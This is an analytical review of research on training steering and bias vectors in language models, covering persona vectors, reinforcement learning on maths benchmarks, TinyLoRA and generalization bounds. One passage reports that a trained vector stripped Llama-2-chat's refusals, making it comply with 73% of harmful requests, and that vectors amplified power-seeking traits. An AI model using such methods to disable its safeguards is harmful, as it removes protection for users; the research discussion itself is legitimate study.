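The vectors work in both directions, but at normal strength none of the three moves the rating by a full point. Doubling a vector strengthens its effect. A vector for invented facts moved the rating further, from 1.37 to 2.64.

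The baselines are two ways of computing a vector without training. Contrastive activation addition, the better known, runs the model on the same multiple-choice question with each of two answer letters and averages the difference between the resulting hidden states. Both baselines had weaker effects than the trained vector. The gap was largest for harmful requests, which Llama-2-7b-chat normally refuses. Adding the trained vector made the model comply with 73% of them, while neither computed vector made it comply with any. The test set had only 100 requests, but a change from 0% to 73% is far too large to be chance. Subtracting the trained vector reduced the success rate of an attack that appends a string of odd characters to the request from 16% to 0%.

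Cao and colleagues also report that the vector produced a wider range of effects than LoRA trained with DPO on the power-seeking data. The comparison favours the vector, which was trained for 20 epochs at a learning rate of 5e-4, whereas LoRA was trained for two epochs at 2e-4. The vector's training also included the reverse direction, while LoRA was tested with its sign reversed without having been trained for it.

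The persona vectors did not measurably harm Llama-2's general knowledge. The model scored 45.9% on a sample of 1,710 MMLU questions without a vector and between 45.4% and 46.0% with one added or subtracted. These differences are well within the sampling error of about 1.2 points. The test did not include doubled vectors or the vector that removes refusals.

Adding the vectors for power and wealth together raised the two ratings to 2.67 and 2.30, higher than each vector achieved alone. Cao and colleagues call this synergy. A simpler explanation is that the two traits overlap, so each vector contains some of the other and adding them strengthens both.

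These results show that a single bias vector can change one trait of a model that has already been preference-tuned. Ordinary preference tuning aims more broadly to improve answers to all kinds of requests, and testing whether a bias vector can do this would require a comparison with full DPO on a general dataset. The same loss could equally be used to train all the biases of GPT-2 or OPT instead of v.

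### Reinforcement learning from correct answers

Sinii and colleagues trained one vector after every layer, with a reward in place of preference pairs. For each mathematics problem the model writes N solutions. A solution earns a reward of 1 if it has the correct result inside a "boxed" marker, a convention from mathematical typesetting, and 0 otherwise. Each solution's advantage is its reward minus the average reward for that problem:

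```
a_i  =  r_i − (r_1 + r_2 + ... + r_N)/N
```

Training then changes the vectors along the gradient of each solution's log-probability, multiplied by its advantage. If 4 of 16 solutions are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so training makes each correct solution more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and each wrong one less likely, with a weight of 0.25. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update.

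This may be why the number of attempts differed between models. Qwen2.5-1.5B initially solved 0.63% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. If all the problems were equally hard for it, 16 attempts would include a correct one only 10% of the time. Sinii and colleagues used 64 attempts, which raises this to 33%.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the vectors have 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 parameters, about 0.0016% of the model. The LoRA runs used rank 4 on the last linear layer of each MLP and trained about 2.4 million parameters, 18 times as many. As in earlier experiments, the vectors needed a much higher learning rate than full training. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the rates were 5e-4 for the vectors and 5e-7 for full training.

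The first version of the paper, from May 2025, uses GSM8K and MATH, a harder set of competition problems. Each score below is the average accuracy over eight attempts at 500 test problems, after training on the same dataset.

| Model | Dataset | Untrained | Vectors | LoRA | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 0.63 | 73.84 | 76.49 | 78.91 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 29.26 | 79.89 | 85.41 | 86.49 |
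| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 1.08 | 70.36 | 74.24 | 76.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GSM8K | 66.03 | 87.22 | 85.41 | 87.22 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | 1.51 | 51.39 | 53.68 | 44.48 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 28.73 | 65.27 | 69.35 | 70.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 0.76 | 22.05 | 24.32 | 27.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH | 32.51 | 50.81 | 50.40 | 52.39 |

The vectors achieved 88% to 100% of full training's improvement on GSM8K. But they trailed full training by at least five points in five of the eight rows, which is too large a gap to call a "match". In those five rows, LoRA made up 43% to 84% of the difference. Sinii and colleagues write that LoRA "always" bridges the gap, and they think this is because it can add something different for each token. This explanation is plausible, though LoRA's additional parameters could also have helped.

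On Qwen2.5-1.5B with MATH, the vectors and LoRA both beat full training, LoRA by nine points, so full training probably fell short of its potential there. Sinii and colleagues attribute the vectors' advantage to the regularizing effect of training few parameters. A poorly chosen learning rate could also explain it, since their tables list only one rate for each model and method, and they acknowledge that they explored only a narrow range of settings.

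### The published version

The version that Sinii and colleagues presented at the EMNLP conference in November 2025 makes a stronger claim about accuracy, which is that the vectors match full reinforcement learning. Its results come from a larger training set, DeepScaleR, and six harder tests, including problems from the American AIME competition. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, in *Think small*, a poster on this work, give the averages over the six tests:

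| Model | Untrained | Vectors | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 18.1 | 33.9 | 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 24.8 | 43.3 | 43.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.3 | 23.2 | 22.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2 | 36.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.1 | 42.3 | 41.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.9 | 9.1 | 11.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.7 | 26.1 | 26.1 |

With the vectors, six of the seven models score within a point of full training. The exception, Llama-3.1-8B, achieved 68% of full training's improvement. These figures are better main evidence than the earlier ones because they cover more models and tests, and because full training no longer loses by a wide margin in any comparison. They do not explain why the earlier gaps of five to seven points on GSM8K no longer appear. The new tests may be less sensitive to the kind of error that the vectors leave uncorrected, or the later runs may have had better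 settings.

In reinforcement learning, training only vectors reduces memory use and speeds up data transfers, but the faster transfers shorten most runs only slightly. One program usually generates solutions while another trains the model, and the trainer has to send its changes to the generator after every step. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Sinii and colleagues report that a transfer took 0.07 seconds with vectors and 5.32 seconds with full training, or 22 seconds and 28 minutes over a whole run. The optimizer's stored averages took 128 KB instead of 7.5 GB. The runs in the paper's first version lasted between 2.5 and 120 hours on 16 H100 graphics cards, so half an hour is a small part of most of them. Generating the solutions takes about as long with either method.

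### Finding words in the vectors

A model chooses its next token by comparing the final hidden state with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. Sinii and colleagues compared their trained vectors with these stored vectors in the same way, a technique known as the logit lens. For each layer, they found the 50 tokens whose stored vectors were closest in direction to that layer's trained vector, then asked OpenAI's o3 model to translate the tokens and sort them into topics.

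In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on GSM8K, the layer-2 vector was close to programming terms and to names such as "Antonio" and "Switzerland". The layer-17 vector was close to "correctness", "precision" and "confirmation", and the layer-30 vector to "because", "therefore" and "however". Sinii and colleagues suggest that the middle layers verify each step and the last layers link statements together.

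That goes beyond the evidence. A vector near the word "correctness" need not cause any checking, and the experiment did not test whether the model made more mistakes with the layer-17 vector removed. A language model asked to find topics in 50 tokens will usually find some, and the experiment included no control list from a random vector. The early layers are the hardest to interpret, because almost the whole network can still transform their signal.

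### Training one layer at a time

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, tested some of these effects directly. They trained a single vector at one layer, repeated this for each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and evaluated the models on the same six tests. They sampled tokens from the trained models according to the tokens' probabilities, and tested the untrained models both this way and with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token.

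| Set-up | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| untrained, random choice | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| untrained, greedy | 24.8 | 21.5 |
| one vector, layer 9 | 37.6 | 24.7 |
| a vector at every layer | 42.9 | 25.8 |
| full training | 43.8 | 26.4 |

The best single layer in the Qwen model, layer 16, reached 40.1. Its vector of 3,584 numbers gave 87% of full training's improvement over random choice, but layers 23 and 24 reached only about 21.

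The last layer is the easiest to interpret because only a normalization and the comparison with the vocabulary follow it. In the Qwen model, a vector there scored 29.4, achieving about half of full training's improvement. The vector was closest to the word "To", with a cosine similarity of 0.37. This is well above chance, since a random direction's best match in a vocabulary of that size would typically be about 0.08. In the Llama model, the closest words were variants of "Step" and "final", and the highest similarity was only 0.12.

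The model adds this vector at every position, but the vector mainly affects the first word of the answer. If it adds 2 to the score of "To", the softmax raises a probability of 30% to 76%, but a probability of 0.01% to only 0.07%. "To" is a natural way to begin a solution and rarely fits in the middle of a sentence, so a constant addition can act almost as if it applied only to the first word.

Sinii and colleagues then put "To" at the start of the untrained Qwen model's answers. This raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points with both greedy decoding and sampling, about three quarters of the gain from the last-layer vector with sampling. Starting the Llama model's answers with "Step" also helped, and with greedy decoding it worked better than the vector, probably because the vector also disturbs later words.

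The vector one layer earlier passes through a whole block. In the Qwen model, adding it after the attention block preserved more than half of its gain, so most of its effect came from the MLP and the final choice of words. Adding it only to the input of one attention head's value map supplied the rest, which is consistent with the algebra of value biases. Adding it to the input of any single head's query or key map had little effect. A vector trained directly after attention scored 38.8, at least as high as one trained before attention. Besides promoting "To", it made words such as "calculations" more likely where the model might have written "solution", which may keep the model from finishing too early.

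Vectors at different layers reach similar scores but work in partly different ways. The change an early vector causes shifts direction as it passes through the network and is soon almost at right angles to the vectors trained for later layers. Sinii and colleagues also moved complete sets of vectors between related models. Vectors from Qwen2.5-1.5B gave its instruction-tuned version 94% of the improvement that version got from its own vectors. But vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worse, so the directions do not remain useful after every kind of further training.

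### Reinforcement learning with 13 parameters

Some tasks require training far fewer parameters than one vector per layer. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained a Qwen2.5 model of about 8 billion parameters to 91% accuracy on GSM8K by changing 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. The per-layer vectors for Llama-3.1-8B contain ten thousand times as many numbers.

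Their method, TinyLoRA, changes weights instead of biases. Ordinary LoRA cannot be this small, because even at rank 1 it needs two vectors as long as the sides of the weight matrix. TinyLoRA starts by splitting each frozen matrix W into its strongest input directions V, its strongest output directions U and their strengths Σ, so that W is approximately UΣVᵀ. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which builds on the method, gives the change to the matrix as

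```
ΔW  =  U Σ (v_1 P_1 + v_2 P_2 + ... + v_u P_u) Vᵀ
```

The matrices P_1 to P_u are small, random and fixed, and training changes only the numbers v_1 to v_u. Each number therefore controls one random mix of directions that the weight matrix already uses. The model has many more than 13 weight matrices, so most must share these numbers or stay unchanged.

On harder tests, including AIME and MATH500, Morris and colleagues kept 90% of the improvement while training a thousandth as many parameters. This suggests that additive vectors work well here because the task needs very little adjustment, not because biases are the ideal parameters to adjust. Earlier experiments that trained random subsets of BERT's parameters suggested something similar for classification.

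Morris and colleagues also report that supervised fine-tuning needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than reinforcement learning does to reach the same performance. A likely reason is that supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce every word of the reference solution, including arbitrary phrasing, whereas a reward for the correct result lets the model keep its own way of writing. This may help explain why BitFit trailed full fine-tuning on T5's instruction data while layer-wise vectors nearly match full reinforcement learning on mathematics. The tasks also differ, since the instruction data covered hundreds of kinds of request.

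Very small updates also make it possible to prove something about new problems. If B bits describe an update and training used n independent problems with rewards of 0 or 1, a textbook bound holds with 95% probability:

```
training accuracy − true accuracy  ≤  √((B ln 2 + ln 20) / 2n)
```

Thirteen 16-bit numbers take up 208 bits, which gives a bound of 0.086 with 10,000 problems, so accuracy on new problems should be at most 8.6 percentage points lower than in training. For 131,072 such numbers, the bound is about 8.5, or 850 points, which is "vacuous" because accuracy can't fall by more than 100 points. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* uses TinyLoRA to obtain more refined bounds that are informative. The layer-wise vectors may generalize just as well, but this argument can't prove it unless they are compressed much further.

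### Does reinforcement learning only amplify existing skills?

In the first version of their paper, Sinii and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning strengthens reasoning that a model already has and does not create new abilities. They assume that vectors can only amplify existing features, so if vectors do as well as full training, full training must mostly amplify existing features too. In the abstract of the EMNLP version, they leave out this argument and claim only that reasoning needs very few trained parameters.

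The experiments with random networks showed that the assumption does not hold in general. The result with 13 parameters is harder to dismiss, because 26 bytes cannot hold the methods of arithmetic, so nearly everything the model needs to solve the problems must already be in the frozen weights. But 91% is the final score, not the size of the improvement, and GSM8K is easy for a model of this size. The result is weak evidence about whether longer training on much harder problems could create a new ability.

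Much of the rise from about 1% to over 70% on GSM8K may come from learning the answer format rather than from better reasoning. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored higher on MATH (1.51%) than on GSM8K (0.63%), even though MATH has competition problems and GSM8K has grade-school ones, so these scores are not a sensible measure of mathematical skill. The model probably solved some problems without putting the result in the required box. Training vectors on GSM8K alone raised its MATH score to 48.69%, close to the 51.39% reached by training on MATH itself. For Llama-3.1-8B, vectors trained on GSM8K scored slightly higher on MATH than vectors trained on MATH (22.81% against 22.05%). Grade-school problems can hardly have taught the models competition mathematics, so these results support the view that training brought out a skill they already had, or simply taught them to present it.

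The strongest evidence comes from changing how the untrained models generate answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores 14.3 with random sampling and 43.8 after full training. Without any training, greedy decoding adds 10.5 points, and starting the answer with "To" adds another 10 or 11. Together they raise the score to about 35, which closes roughly 70% of the gap. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, greedy decoding alone closes two thirds of the gap. Most of the measured improvement in these two models therefore consists of producing good solutions more reliably, and this conclusion does not depend on any assumption about what vectors can do.

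Where LoRA does better than vectors, it might be adding something new to the model or reaching an existing skill that vectors cannot reach. BitFit's results on large datasets are ambiguous in the same way. If full training was under-tuned, a vector that matches its performance still falls short of the best that reinforcement learning can do.

Reinforcement learning also favours amplification, at least at first, because a problem contributes nothing until the model solves it by chance. Over many steps, though, a model could combine small successes into solutions it would almost never have produced at the start. One could look for such cases by telling the untrained model how to box its answers, letting it attempt each problem a thousand times, and checking whether the trained model reliably solves any problem that the untrained one never solved. If full training produced many such cases and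 vectors produced none, that would be evidence of a new skill that biases cannot supply.
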